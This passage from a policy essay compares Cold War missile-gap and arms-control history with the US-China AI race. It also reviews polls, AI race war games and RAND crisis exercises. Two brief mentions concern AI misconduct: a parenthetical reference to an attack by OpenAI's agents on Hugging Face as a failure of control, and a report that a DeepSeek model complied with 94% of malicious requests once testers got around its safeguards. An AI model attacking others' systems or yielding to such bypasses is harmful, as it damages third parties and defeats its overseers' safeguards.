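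*New Competitive Strategies Tools and Methodologies* (Andre, 1990), a contractor's history commissioned by the Pentagon, gives the fullest account in English of Marshall's reasoning. Marshall saw an essentially endless competition in which both sides were short of resources. He thought that before buying a weapon, officials should ask what strategy suited that part of the competition, including how fast and how stable they wanted it to be. They should then try to reach their goals at a lower cost than the Soviets paid to reach theirs. Marshall believed a government could partly choose the pace of the race, which McNamara had treated as a product of mutual fear.

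Marshall's interest in how organizations behave also helps explain the missile gap. Balzer (2024) describes work in which Marshall and Joseph Loftus, a RAND colleague, argued that the German invasion had left the Soviets inclined to spend heavily on air defense and regional nuclear forces. The Soviet army, which at first controlled the long-range missiles, had little interest in striking across oceans. An analyst who knew this might have expected the Soviets to build few ICBMs and many shorter-range missiles, as they did. Americans had assumed that Moscow would give priority to striking the United States, and the strategist Albert Wohlstetter later pointed out that they had underestimated the missiles aimed at Europe by about as much as they had overestimated the ICBMs.

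Wohlstetter (1974) attacked the action–reaction theory itself. *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* tested the popular claim that the United States invariably overestimated Soviet forces and then overbuilt. He compared the 51 long-term forecasts in the defense secretary's annual statements to Congress from 1962 onward with what the Soviets later deployed. The bottom of the forecast range never exceeded the real number, the middle exceeded it twice, and the top reached it only nine times.

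| Soviet weapon | Forecasts | Middle of forecast as a share of the real total | Middle of forecast as a share of the real increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 11 | 67% | 33% |
| Submarine missiles | 15 | 74% | 47% |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 91% | not calculated |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 77% | not calculated |

The last column is more damaging. Many of the missiles in each forecast already existed or were under construction at the time, so predicting them took no foresight. The Soviets built about three new ICBMs for every one the forecasters expected. Wohlstetter thought that embarrassment over the missile gap had led officials to underestimate the Soviet force, as had their belief that the Soviets would be content with enough missiles to destroy a few American cities. In April 1965 McNamara said there was no sign that the Soviets wanted a force as large as America's. Between October 1966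 and October 1967, their ICBM force grew from 340 launchers to 720.

Wohlstetter also doubted that overestimates speed up a race at all. If a rival looks overwhelming, a response may seem futile, and he recalled that McNamara had argued against a large missile defense mainly on these grounds. An underestimate can encourage an ambitious program that accurate figures would have discouraged. By this reasoning, an inflated estimate of China's AI programs could lead Washington to give up on one part of the contest instead of racing harder in it, though nothing suggests this has happened.

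His figures deserve some caution. They start in February 1962, just after the worst overestimate of the period. The 51 forecasts overlap heavily, so they amount to far fewer independent mistakes. They also count missiles and bombers rather than warheads, and in the late 1960s the United States was increasing its striking power by putting several warheads on each missile. He did disprove the claim that officials "invariably" overestimated Soviet forces. He thought they sometimes guess high, sometimes low, and sometimes get it right.

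Another of Wohlstetter's findings is the best evidence from this period for the strategists' view. American spending on strategic forces was high from 1956 to 1961 and fell steeply after Washington learned that it was ahead, as it would if governments relax when they discover a lead. But Wohlstetter credited new technology, which let the military keep a safer force for less money, and the number of missiles rose while the budget fell. Spending had also been high partly because Americans feared they were behind.

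### The treaty of 1972

In 1972 President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed agreements that severely limited missile defenses on both sides and put five-year limits on offensive missiles. The limits on defenses were a clear case of restraint between rivals. The action–reaction argument had provided a reason for them, since a defense that the other side would overwhelm was a poor use of money. They also fit Marshall's approach, as Pentagon planners in his tradition later listed choosing not to compete as one of four options, alongside investing to keep a lead, holding one's own and coping with a rival's advantage.

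The United States accepted the treaty's limits around 1970, when it had lost most of its lead over the Soviet Union. In the early 1960s, when it knew it had a wide lead, it kept building until it had more than 1,000 missiles. This history is evidence against the view that a large lead produces restraint. Time's *Arms Control Another Missile Gap*, published before the talks, described officials who believed that Moscow was building up to equality so as not to negotiate from weakness. A country that is behind has good reason to refuse an agreement that would keep it there. Georgy Arbatov, a leading Soviet expert on America, said that the narrower gap would make it easier for the two sides to act on limits.

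Warnke (2019) notes in *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* that the Senate approved the agreements in exchange for an extensive program of American modernization. The Soviets meanwhile kept building missiles with several warheads each, so the two sides limited their defenses while putting more effort into offensive weapons.

Wohlstetter's articles appeared two years later, and Warnke reads them as an attempt to undermine the agreements and Nixon's policy of easing tensions. Warnke's grandfather, the former Pentagon official Paul C. Warnke, answered Wohlstetter in 1975 without disputing his figures. He compared the two countries to apes "jogging in tandem on a treadmill to nowhere", copying each other for advantages that neither could use. In the 1960s, he said, the United States had answered Soviet missile defenses with defenses of its own and with multiple warheads, and the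 Soviets were now following. He proposed that Washington suspend many of its programs and continue the suspension only if Moscow froze its own. The treaty on missile defenses stayed in force until 2002. Neither man's argument seems to have changed many minds on the other side.

### Team B

Two years after Wohlstetter's articles, the debate shifted from what the Soviets were building to what they wanted. The president's board of outside intelligence advisers had proposed letting independent experts reread the CIA's secret evidence and write a rival estimate. William Colby, then head of the CIA, refused in 1975. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reports that his successor, George Bush, agreed in 1976, an election year in which President Ford faced a strong challenge from the right wing of his party.

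Two of the three outside teams studied Soviet air defenses and missile accuracy. The third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet objectives. "Team B" usually refers to this third group. Its top-secret report, the CIA's *Intelligence Community Experiment in Competitive Analysis*, is dated December 1976.

Team B accused the CIA of mirror-imaging, which means assuming that an opponent reasons as you do. A defense of the exercise by the National Institute for Public Policy (2025) adds that Team B found analysts looking at each Soviet weapon in isolation and ignoring Soviet culture and politics. The charge of mirror-imaging had some force, since forecasters in the 1960s had assumed that Moscow shared American ideas about how many missiles were enough. Team B went on to claim that the Soviet Union was seeking the ability to strike first and that its large, growing economy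 could pay for a rapid military expansion.

Later research has largely contradicted those conclusions. An encyclopedia article, *Team B*, quotes the scholar Raymond Garthoff, who compared the report with declassified records and found that virtually all its criticisms "proved to be wrong". In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), Pavel Podvig examined the fear of a Soviet first strike. He concluded that Moscow could have gained little politically from the theoretical ability to launch one, because the outcome was too uncertain and the remaining American forces were too strong.

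The report's defenders and critics can both be right, because the defenders mostly praise its method and the critics mostly attack its conclusions. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* took a similar view soon afterwards. It accepted the idea of outside review and found some of the technical criticism valid, but its main complaint was that the team on Soviet objectives represented only one segment of opinion. A panel chosen that way was likely to replace the CIA's assumption with one of its own.

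Tying Team B to a decision is harder than judging its accuracy. *Team B: The trillion dollar experiment*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, asks whether the outsiders contributed to the American military buildup of the 1980s. The timing makes this possible, and the report's view of Soviet aims resembled that of people around President Reagan. But the buildup came several years after the report, the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, and Reagan's supporters had their own reasons to want a larger military. The report may have changed few minds and mainly given official backing to what its readers already thought. Scholars could compare the report with the records only after declassification, when the buildup was long over.

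### The Pentagon's competitive strategies initiative

In February 1986 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger announced that competitive strategies would be a major theme of his department. Marshall's ideas had finally become official policy, with help from Graham Allison, a Harvard scholar who had worked with Marshall at RAND. According to Andre, planners were to choose an American move, predict the Soviet response, and work out the American answer to it, sometimes looking twenty years or more ahead.

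The method could be used for restraint as well as advantage. One stated aim was to steer the competition into more stable and less threatening areas, for instance by leading the Soviets to spend on defense at the expense of their offensive forces. In the standard example, American bombers could get through Soviet air defenses, so the Soviets kept paying for more of those defenses, which left less money for missiles aimed at the United States.

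In 1987, a fifteen-person task force spent three months studying a possible war in Europe. It recommended, among other things, striking Soviet airfields and command posts with unmanned weapons and long-range munitions. Its work then went to a feasibility review, an intelligence review and a committee that ran war games. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, later found that the war games had not clearly validated the strategies. The committee recognized this and blamed its six-month deadline.

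Andre records that the council in charge of the program, chaired by the defense secretary, met six times and never recommended a decision directly related to the long competition with the Soviet Union. No defense secretary made such a decision either. By the time Andre finished his history in 1990, the program had all but dissolved. He sympathized with the program and wrote for the office that ran it, so his account of its failure is more credible than his verdict that it was "at least a qualified success".

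The Soviets paid much closer attention. From the autumn of 1987, scores of articles in the Soviet press attacked the initiative, many of them by Arbatov. Andre suspects that it had more impact in the Soviet Union than in the United States. A public announcement that Washington meant to exploit Soviet weaknesses had alarmed Moscow, even though no procurement decision backed it. Critics of competitive-strategy framing could fairly cite this as a case of language affecting a rival, but they lack evidence that the Soviets built anything in response.

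### The treaty of 1987

In December 1987, while the initiative was under way, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, agreeing to eliminate their ground-launched missiles with ranges between roughly 300 and 3,400 miles. One might conclude from the timing that a hard-headed strategy of competition helped to produce the treaty.

From the summer of 1987, some Pentagon officials worried that the draft INF Treaty would seriously restrict the non-nuclear weapons on which their strategies depended. The Heritage Foundation's *The Competitive Strategies Concept*, which supported the Pentagon's competitive strategies initiative, called the loss of the conventional ground-launched cruise missile a mistake that competitive planning might have prevented. Pentagon planners studied arms control in 1988 and concluded that it was both cooperative and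 competitive, but they spent much of their effort listing Western weapons that future treaties should not restrict.

Historians of the 1987 INF Treaty emphasize causes other than competitive strategy. *Nuclear Abolitionism, Strategic Defense Initiative, and the 1987 INF Treaty* stresses that Reagan abhorred nuclear weapons and wanted to eliminate them. *Elusive Equality*, Nathan's dissertation on the arms race in Europe, gives weight to new ideas and personal relationships that led Mikhail Gorbachev to give up the Soviet pursuit of nuclear equality and make numerous concessions. Reagan had pursued hard-line policies toward Moscow in his first years in office, and the treaty shows that such a rivalry can produce a real limit on weapons, but it is poor evidence that competitive strategy produced that limit.

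### Who controlled the findings

The table sorts the four episodes by what followed the assessment. It does not assume that the assessment was the cause.

| Episode | What Washington did | When a correction came | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile gap | Built up to 1,054 ICBMs by 1967 | 1961, and building continued | Buildup |
| Action–reaction debate | Limited missile defenses, modernized offensive forces | 1974, after the treaty, which survived | Restraint in defenses, buildup in offense |
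| Team B | Spent far more on the military in the 1980s, for several reasons | Long after the buildup | Possible contribution to a buildup |
| Competitive strategies | Took no decision | None came before the initiative dissolved | No visible effect in Washington |

These outcomes depended much more on who could see an assessment, who could quote it, and whose budget it threatened than on how accurate it was.

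Secrecy made mistakes in both directions hard to correct. During the missile gap, politicians who had heard the forecasts' conclusions could repeat them, but outsiders couldn't check them. Wohlstetter observed that critics who complained about secrecy in the 1960s also benefited from it, because nobody could publicly compare past forecasts with Soviet deployments until the government declassified the numbers. Claims that the forecasts regularly exaggerated Soviet deployments went unchallenged for years. Within weeks of Team B's report, newspapers were publishing its alarming conclusions, though the evidence behind them stayed secret.

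The armed services had their own stakes in the estimates. The CIA review of the missile gap notes that the Air Force often dissented because it considered them too low, and the Army because it considered them too high. The Air Force ran the American long-range missile program, and a larger Soviet threat strengthened its case for money. The Army had no such program to defend. Each service's judgment could drift toward its own interests without any dishonesty.

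Service interests did even more damage to the competitive strategies initiative. The task force's list of promising weapons favored unmanned systems and hardly mentioned manned aircraft, the services' traditional priority. When Weinberger's staff asked for programs that supported competitive strategies, one service replied that its existing budget plan was a competitive strategy. The war-game committee needed to know about secret weapons programs, but the Pentagon largely kept them out of the games. Andre reports concern that some of those programs might do badly and lose funding. In a November 1988 memo, the deputy defense secretary stopped the effort to include them. Andre's sources believed that the services and the Joint Staff had prompted the memo. The next March, the chairman of an outside advisory group wrote to the new defense secretary, Dick Cheney, about the initiative's future.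 Cheney's aides initialed the letter but apparently never showed it to him.

Andre's account comes from the losing side, and military officers had reasonable objections, including cost and the weakness of the simulations. Still, the episode suggests that organizations accept an assessment more readily when it supports buying more of what they already buy than when it supports something different. A careful comparison concluding that Washington could slow down would face the same problem, since few organizations gain from slowing down.

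### How far the comparison with AI goes

Satellites settled the dispute over the missile gap because Soviet launchers were large and stood in the open, so the CIA could keep an accurate, current count. Photographs cannot show how capable an AI model is, which is one reason estimates of the American lead still range from about three to nine months. Today's AI assessments resemble the missile estimates of 1960, made before the CIA had a reliable count, more than those of 1962. New evidence is likely to narrow the range but not eliminate it.

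Corrections would also have to come faster. Almost four years passed between the forecast of 500 Soviet missiles and the estimate that lowered the number to 10 to 25. An official overestimate of Chinese AI that lasted that long could shape several generations of models. Better counting would improve only estimates of capabilities. Team B's central claims were about Soviet aims, and whether Beijing is racing to superintelligence is also a question about aims, which counting chips cannot settle.

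Missiles were also less tied to private business than AI is. The American armed services competed for public money during the Cold War and answered, at least formally, to a defense secretary. AI companies own most of the evidence about their models and earn money by releasing them. Each new American missile gave the Soviets little technical help, whereas American AI models make it easier for Chinese companies to follow.

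The arms control treaties of 1972 and 1987 are good evidence that intense rivals can accept limits on a weapon they both fear, but much weaker evidence about rivals who do not yet agree on whether there is something to fear. The American and Soviet governments already accepted that a nuclear war would be a disaster for both, and had seen the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Their negotiators could therefore argue about numbers and inspection without first having to agree that the danger was real. Loss of control over AI has no comparable precedent, and experts still disagree about how likely it is.

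## Survey experiments and simulation exercises

Historians can't learn from Cold War records what Washington would have done if its analysts had described the Soviet Union differently, but experimenters can compare responses to different descriptions by randomly assigning who reads which one. Some researchers have done this in surveys of the American public. Others have had people play governments and AI companies to see whether they would race.

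### Four accounts of an arms race

The best-known experiment predates ChatGPT by more than four years. Zhang and Dafoe (2019) reported in *Artificial Intelligence* on a survey of 2,000 American adults that YouGov conducted for them in June 2018. Both researchers worked with Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI. They chose the sample to represent the country and preregistered their analysis plan.

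Everyone first read that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" was beginning, in which the United States and China were spending billions on surveillance, autonomous weapons and cyber operations. Chance then assigned each person to one of four groups:

- The control group, of 510 people, read nothing more.
- A second group, of 505, read a nationalist message. It reported that some military and technology leaders wanted the government to invest much more in order to stay ahead of China. It also quoted a leaked memo by a senior National Security Council official, who wrote that China had its own "21st Century Manhattan Project" and was on a path to getting there first.
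- A third group, of 493, read a warning about war. The two countries might rush out military systems they could not fully understand or control, and an accident might escalate to nuclear weapons. The message ended with Elon Musk's view that national competition over AI was the most likely cause of a third world war.
- The last group, of 492, read the same warning with a quotation from the physicist Stephen Hawking in place of Musk's. Hawking said AI could be the worst event in the history of civilization, but could also be created for the good of the world.

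All four groups then rated their agreement with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers, even if that meant giving up some advantages. The table combines "strongly" and "somewhat" responses for both agreement and disagreement. The remaining respondents were neutral or didn't know.

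| Message | Invest more: agree | Invest more: disagree | Cooperate: agree | Cooperate: disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 14% | 49% | 16% |
| Nationalist | 48% | 17% | 46% | 19% |
| War risk (Musk) | 46% | 20% | 50% | 16% |
| War risk (Hawking) | 50% | 13% | 51% | 15% |

The nationalist message did not raise support for military AI. With groups of this size, a gap of less than about six percentage points could easily be chance, so the true effect on support probably lay between a fall of eight points and a rise of five. For support for cooperation, the range was probably a fall of nine points to a rise of four. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that one nationalist paragraph persuades few people to support military AI. It is weaker evidence against a drop in support for cooperation, which worries critics of rivalry framing more.

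Only the warning that ended with Musk had a clear effect. Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the online chapter on this experiment, reports that it reduced agreement with more military investment by 27%, though the share who agreed fell only from 49% to 46%. The 27% seems to refer to the fall in the average score on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), from about 0.62 to 0.43 among people who gave an opinion. The same fall on a scale from 1 to 5 would be about 5%, so the percentage depends mostly on where the scale starts. In their summary, Zhang and Dafoe write that the message "slightly" reduced support.

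Even this result may be a fluke. The Hawking version had the same paragraph about accidental war and changed nothing. Three messages and two statements also make six comparisons, and if none of the messages had any effect, there would still be roughly a one in four chance that at least one comparison looked significant. If the effect is real, Musk's remark may have worked because he blamed competition between nations, while Hawking blamed poor management of the technology.

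The experiment also had no group without the race framing. The control group read about an arms race, and both statements mentioned one. Zhang and Dafoe therefore measured the effect of adding an argument to a description of a race. Critics could say that the description had already influenced the control group, and nothing in the data contradicts this.

The answers to the two statements were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05, and −0.12, still very weak, after the Musk warning. Many people evidently saw no conflict between arming and cooperating. This is some evidence against the claim that rivalry makes any mutual limit look like a loss, at least for ordinary Americans. The Center for the Governance of AI concluded that people who want to warn the public about an arms race have to explain that military investment can make cooperation less likely.

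The experiment by Zhang and Dafoe gives only rough evidence about whether language changes beliefs, which is the first step in a causal chain that leads to decisions and then to the rival's response. They asked people which policies they preferred, but not whether they thought China would keep an agreement or whether a delay would be fatal.

### What recent polls can add

Newer polls cover China and AI regulation together. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, published by the American polling firm Change Research in April 2026, found that most voters, when forced to choose, preferred stricter rules for AI even if China might take the lead. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than Democrats or independents. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reported a similar preference for the news site Semafor, though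 a coalition of artists' organizations that campaigns on AI had paid for that poll. An earlier survey in TIME found that a large majority of voters were skeptical of racing China without domestic regulation.

The public sounds more competitive in response to other poll questions. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that Americans care strongly about keeping an edge over China. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI. These findings are compatible with the Change Research result, because a person can want the lead and still put safety rules first when asked to choose.

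However, a poll that finds a majority for strict rules under one wording does not show how much mentioning China changed people's answers. Mentioning China could lower support by ten points and still leave a majority in favor. To measure this effect, a pollster would ask a random half of the sample whether they wanted stricter rules even if AI developed more slowly, and the other half whether they wanted them even if China took the lead. The difference in support between the halves would be the effect of mentioning China.

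*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international rules for AI to national ones. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference. Rivalry between the United States and China could explain why they differ from the other countries, but people in the leading AI powers may also be more likely than Brazilians, for example, to expect their own governments to write rules that matter. Across the study, people with more internationalist attitudes leaned toward international rules, and people who thought AI riskier leaned toward safety over innovation. Because the study measured these attitudes and did not assign them experimentally, they may not have caused the preferences.

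Testing the strategists' view that measuring a lead makes people more patient would take a different experiment, which Zhang and Dafoe came close to proposing. In a separate part of their survey, 53% of those asked about China rated its AI research above average or best in the world, while 46% of those asked about the United States did. They thought exaggerated accounts of Chinese ability could worsen tensions, and suggested testing how accurate information about both countries changed opinion. The misperception persisted in 2026, when Pew Research Center found that Americans were three times as likely to name China as the more advanced country as to name their own, although many were unsure. Published estimates put the best American models three to nine months ahead. An experiment could tell a random half of such a sample the size of the American lead. If that made them more willing to accept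 a slowdown, it would be some direct evidence for the strategists' view, whereas if it made them keener to protect the lead, it would support the critics.

All these surveys questioned the general public or voters rather than officials or legislators, which limits what they show about government decisions. An official deciding on a testing rule has to consider briefings, colleagues and a budget, and has usually heard about China for years. Reading one paragraph in a survey reproduces little of that. Years of official language could shift opinion more than any experiment has, or could already have shifted it so far that one more paragraph has no effect. In either case, a small effect in a survey would understate the total effect of the language. But public support for regulation may have little influence on what officials do.

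### Intelligence Rising

Simulation exercises are closer to real decision-making than survey experiments are. In *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game that researchers in Cambridge and Oxford developed from 2018, players run the two governments and some of the companies competing over AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

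A game usually had eight to twelve players in four teams, which represented the American government, the Chinese government and two technology companies, such as Microsoft and Tencent. In each turn, which stood for about two years, a team chose up to two policy actions of any kind and decided how to use its research capacity. Teams chose simultaneously and could keep some choices secret. They also held military, cyber and diplomatic power. Research advanced through a fixed sequence of technologies until a team reached radically transformative AI, which might change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A dice roll then helped decide whether the system was safe, and safety research improved the odds.

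Most of the players were not officials. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about AI. The others were for groups such as university and training courses, think tanks, student societies, insurers and AI companies. In at least ten games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance, and in another fifteen, more than half were training for such work. Most players came from Europe and the United States, and about half of the games took place in Britain.

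Gruetzemacher and colleagues give most frequencies in words rather than counts. The main ones are these:

| What happened | How often |
|---|---|
| Companies raced each other when all research was public | Almost always |
| Governments raced through companies they funded or backed | Most games |
| The two governments competed directly, often by nationalizing companies | A large minority |
| The side in second place attacked to stop the leader | Quite a few games |
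| The players agreed to slow down or to build the AI jointly | A few games, and usually at least one party cheated |
| A team held back a finished system because of immediate safety concerns | Never |

The last row is the most striking, because the facilitator explicitly offered teams that choice in almost every game. Many of the players also knew a lot about the dangers and spoke about them in their roles. Companies in the game spent much of their time persuading governments that safety mattered, then neglected it themselves as the end approached. Ignorance of the shared danger therefore does not explain why these players raced.

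Governments that fell behind seemed to fear what would happen to their own political system if the other side got the technology first. Without an earlier treaty to protect them, they tended to treat a rival's imminent success as a threat to their existence, and some attacked. Espionage made this worse, since a team could discover a secret project late and have little time to react. Agreements that players rushed usually failed. The facilitator sometimes asked each party in private whether it would honor a treaty, and made cheating harder if the players had put more work into inspection, but someone still usually cheated.

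The games that went well nearly always involved coordination between the governments, often with trust built over several turns. In a handful of games, players paused before anyone reached the most advanced AI, which gave them time to check its safety. The facilitators came to think that a pact guaranteeing each government's survival, whoever won, was often necessary for a good outcome. In the race models, a believable pact of this kind would lower the follower's enmity and so its reason to cut corners. But the players found such guarantees hard to write, because neither side could be sure the winner would keep its word.

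Some of this racing may have come from the game's rules rather than the players' choices. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the game deals by design with conditions resembling a race, and that its purposes include raising awareness of catastrophic risk. They built it so that companies would pull ahead unless governments acted early, and they made technical progress faster than they expected it to be in reality. Teams also had formal victory conditions. American attempts to nationalize a company had to pass extra checks that Chinese attempts did not, so the finding that nationalization came more easily in China partly reflects the rules.

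The evidence also depends on three facilitators, who all helped design the game, ran the sessions, judged the players' improvised moves, and wrote the paper. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games and relied on memory for much of the rest. The games are least reliable in what they suggest about Beijing. Players portrayed the Chinese government as steadier than the American one and at least as careful about safety, but most of those players were Westerners, who were less comfortable in Chinese roles.

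*Intelligence Rising* cannot test the effect of framing, because every group played under the same competitive description and there was no comparison group that had not heard about a race. The games are more relevant to the later steps of the causal chain, since players made decisions and rivals responded. They suggest that people placed in a race mostly race and that those who are losing can become dangerous, but they do not show that describing AI as a race pushes real governments into one.

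The game's designers could fairly easily test this by randomly assigning groups to different victory conditions. In some groups, teams would be rewarded for finishing ahead, and in others for their own safety and prosperity, whatever their rank. If the second set of groups raced much less, the victory conditions would be causing much of the racing. The designers could also keep the rules the same and change only the opening speech.

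### RAND's Day After exercises

RAND runs exercises in which participants advise the American president during a crisis over AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of one scenario, Two Moonshots. It opens with American intelligence reporting that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a program to achieve AGI within twelve months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company claims to have reached AGI and asks for government support. Someone playing the national security adviser leads the discussion.

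Participants in Two Moonshots often recommended investing more in AI and relaxing energy regulations. Some suggested giving AI laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. Those who thought the first to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures.

Yet people who had read the same alarming report that a rival was sprinting gave different advice. Much of the difference came from whether they worried more about the rival or the technology. Participants who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity recommended speeding up American progress or hindering China's. Others put more weight on the dangers of the technology itself and were willing to give up some advantage over China in return for an understanding with Beijing.

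Two Moonshots is evidence that participants' beliefs were associated with their decisions, but not that the beliefs caused the decisions, because Predd and colleagues did not assign beliefs at random. A participant who already favored competing with China might have played down the risks of AGI to make that recommendation sound reasonable. Participants also made their recommendations in a fictional crisis, with no budget at stake and no Congress to persuade.

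In Two Moonshots, the pressure to race came from the briefing rather than the rules. Many critics think China is not trying to reach superintelligence first, but the scenario begins by telling participants that it is spending huge sums on something close to that. Given that premise, it is unsurprising that some of them wanted to accelerate. China appears only through intelligence reports, so the exercise can't show how Beijing would respond to an American push.

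Strategists can take some encouragement from what participants asked for. Participants wanted the government to understand advanced AI at home and abroad, and to be able to judge quickly whether being first would bring a lasting advantage, which is close to asking for a net assessment. Their views on whether the advantage would last influenced how seriously they took options that might help American AI but damage stability between the two countries. An assessment that found the advantage temporary might have made some participants more cautious, though one that found it permanent could have done the opposite.

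RAND could bring people with government experience together for a controlled test of framing, as it already has for exercises on other AI crises. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in another report titled *Infinite Potential*, drew 119 participants for ten exercises from senior government officials, analysts and subject-matter experts. Their scenario was a pandemic caused by an AI-designed virus and had little to do with racing. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in a third report of that title, convened a mock committee of the president's top security advisers four times to deal with a robot insurgency.

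In such a test, half of the groups would receive the report of a Chinese sprint. The other half would read that China was concentrating on cheap models and industrial robots and had no crash program. A second pair of briefings could present the same facts in different language, with one calling the situation a race and the other a shared hazard. The first pair would show how beliefs about China affect officials' advice, and the second would show how framing affects it. Either comparison would need many more than six runs. If 50% of groups recommended acceleration after one briefing and 70% did after the other, researchers would need about 90 groups per briefing to detect the difference reliably. That would take a lot of officials' time, but RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* reports that the center has already run hundreds of simulations.

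## What AI assessments and lobbying documents say

Participants in survey experiments and simulations all read a description of AI that the researchers wrote, but officials learn about AI from assessments, testimony and policy submissions, whose writers choose what to leave out. If framing AI as a rivalry hides the catastrophic risks that countries share, documents comparing the United States with China should pay little attention to losing control of AI and seldom recommend talks with Beijing. Four prominent documents provide a rough test of this prediction.

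### Four documents on the rivalry

The oldest of these documents is the 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a group of 15 technologists, executives, academics and security professionals. Schmidt and Work warned in its introductory *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* that America was not prepared "to defend or compete in the AI era". The next is the *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (March 2026), in which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets out the main threats to the country. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) describes what intelligence analysts wrote about AI in the assessment.

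The other two come from outside government. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) came out on 14 May, the week of the Beijing summit, and describes one future in which democracies lead in AI and another in which China has nearly caught up. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) appeared in August and examines how artificial general intelligence would change the rivalry.

The table compares the letter from the commission's chairs with the CNAS executive summary, the parts that senior officials are most likely to read.

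| Document | Part compared | Loss of control | Space it gets | Talks with China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2021 | Chairs' letter | Not mentioned | None | Not mentioned |
| Threat assessment, March 2026 | AI findings as Defense One reports them | A warning about AI autonomy in warfare | About a page for AI as a whole | Surveys threats, not policy options |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Whole paper | Not mentioned | None, though about 7% covers safety and safety talks | Supported "when possible" |
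| CNAS, August 2026 | Executive summary | Discussed | One of five mechanisms | One of nine recommendations |

Schmidt and Work's letter fits the critics' claim best. They feared that AI would become a weapon of first resort and that criminals and terrorists would use it, but every danger they named came from somebody hostile. They asked for a White House technology council, a digital service academy, perhaps $35 billion for chip factories and $40 billion for research. They didn't mention AI that its own makers could not control, or anything that Washington and Beijing might discuss. The commission's full report has sixteen chapters, and the one on autonomous weapons proposes a dialogue with China about how AI affects stability in a crisis. Schmidt and Work did not include this proposal among the points they wanted leaders to remember.

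The letter also dates from before ChatGPT, when few people in Washington worried about losing control of AI. The omission of that risk could be due to when the letter was written as easily as to its framing of AI as a long-term competition.

The threat assessment is harder to judge. Defense One reports that ODNI's analysts called AI a defining technology of the century. They also warned that developers need to engineer AI carefully to reduce the dangers of autonomy before anyone deploys it widely. That comes close to a worry about control, but it concerns weapons that act without a human decision, which is a narrower problem than a system that resists its makers. The assessment also mostly covers the coming year, so analysts who thought loss of control was further off would have had a reason to omit it. (The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face came four months later, so milder failures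 of control did fall within the year.)

ODNI's assessment also records cooperation with a country its analysts regard as a rival. It says that Beijing agreed to halt the flow of fentanyl ingredients to North America after President Trump met Xi Jinping in October 2025, and then required export licenses for some of them. The foreword encourages readers to look for "mutually beneficial solutions". Analysts can evidently include a shared problem in a threat assessment once both governments accept that it exists.

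The clearest omission that Defense One found in the 2026 report is AI's role in disinformation and election interference, which the report barely mentions. Intelligence officials had discussed both at length in 2024, but by 2026 the Trump administration had dismantled federal efforts against misinformation. Domestic politics seems a likelier cause of the omission than rivalry, since a government that wanted to make its rivals look dangerous would probably discuss Russian and Chinese disinformation.

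The Cipher Brief cites the 2026 edition of the assessment for the judgment that Beijing aims to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030, but Defense One quotes the same judgment from the 2025 edition. The intelligence agencies may have included it in both.

The CNAS report is the best counterexample to the critics. Its executive summary lists large-scale misalignment or loss of control among five ways AGI could change the balance of power, alongside economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities and political effects. The report recommends that Washington set up diplomatic channels with China on AI, including AGI. It says rivalry and coordination are both necessary and will always be in tension, and advises officials to manage that tension rather than choose between them. It also says building AGI would not automatically bring dominance,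 because a state would still have to turn the technology into wealth or power at a reasonable cost.

The recommendations give less attention to the shared danger, though. Only the diplomatic channels address it directly, though a proposed system for tracking the inputs and performance of frontier models would help. Two others would work against reducing it. CNAS advises Washington to rehearse when and how it might stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first. A Chinese official who read the list would learn that Washington wanted to talk and was also planning sabotage. That could still make sense as policy, but it would make the talks less credible.

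### How Anthropic writes about safety

Anthropic often warns publicly about dangerous AI, so its paper is the most informative of the four. The paper is 5,500 words long, according to Sherwood News' *Anthropic really doesn't want the US to help China with AI* (2026). About 375 of those words are in its two passages on safety, neither of which mentions a system escaping human control.

In the longer passage, Anthropic says that if Chinese companies were level with American ones or close behind, companies in both countries would feel pressure to release models without proper testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate. This matches the models in which a narrow gap makes it worthwhile to skimp on safety. Anthropic then compares the two countries' safety records. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. A US government center found that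 a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

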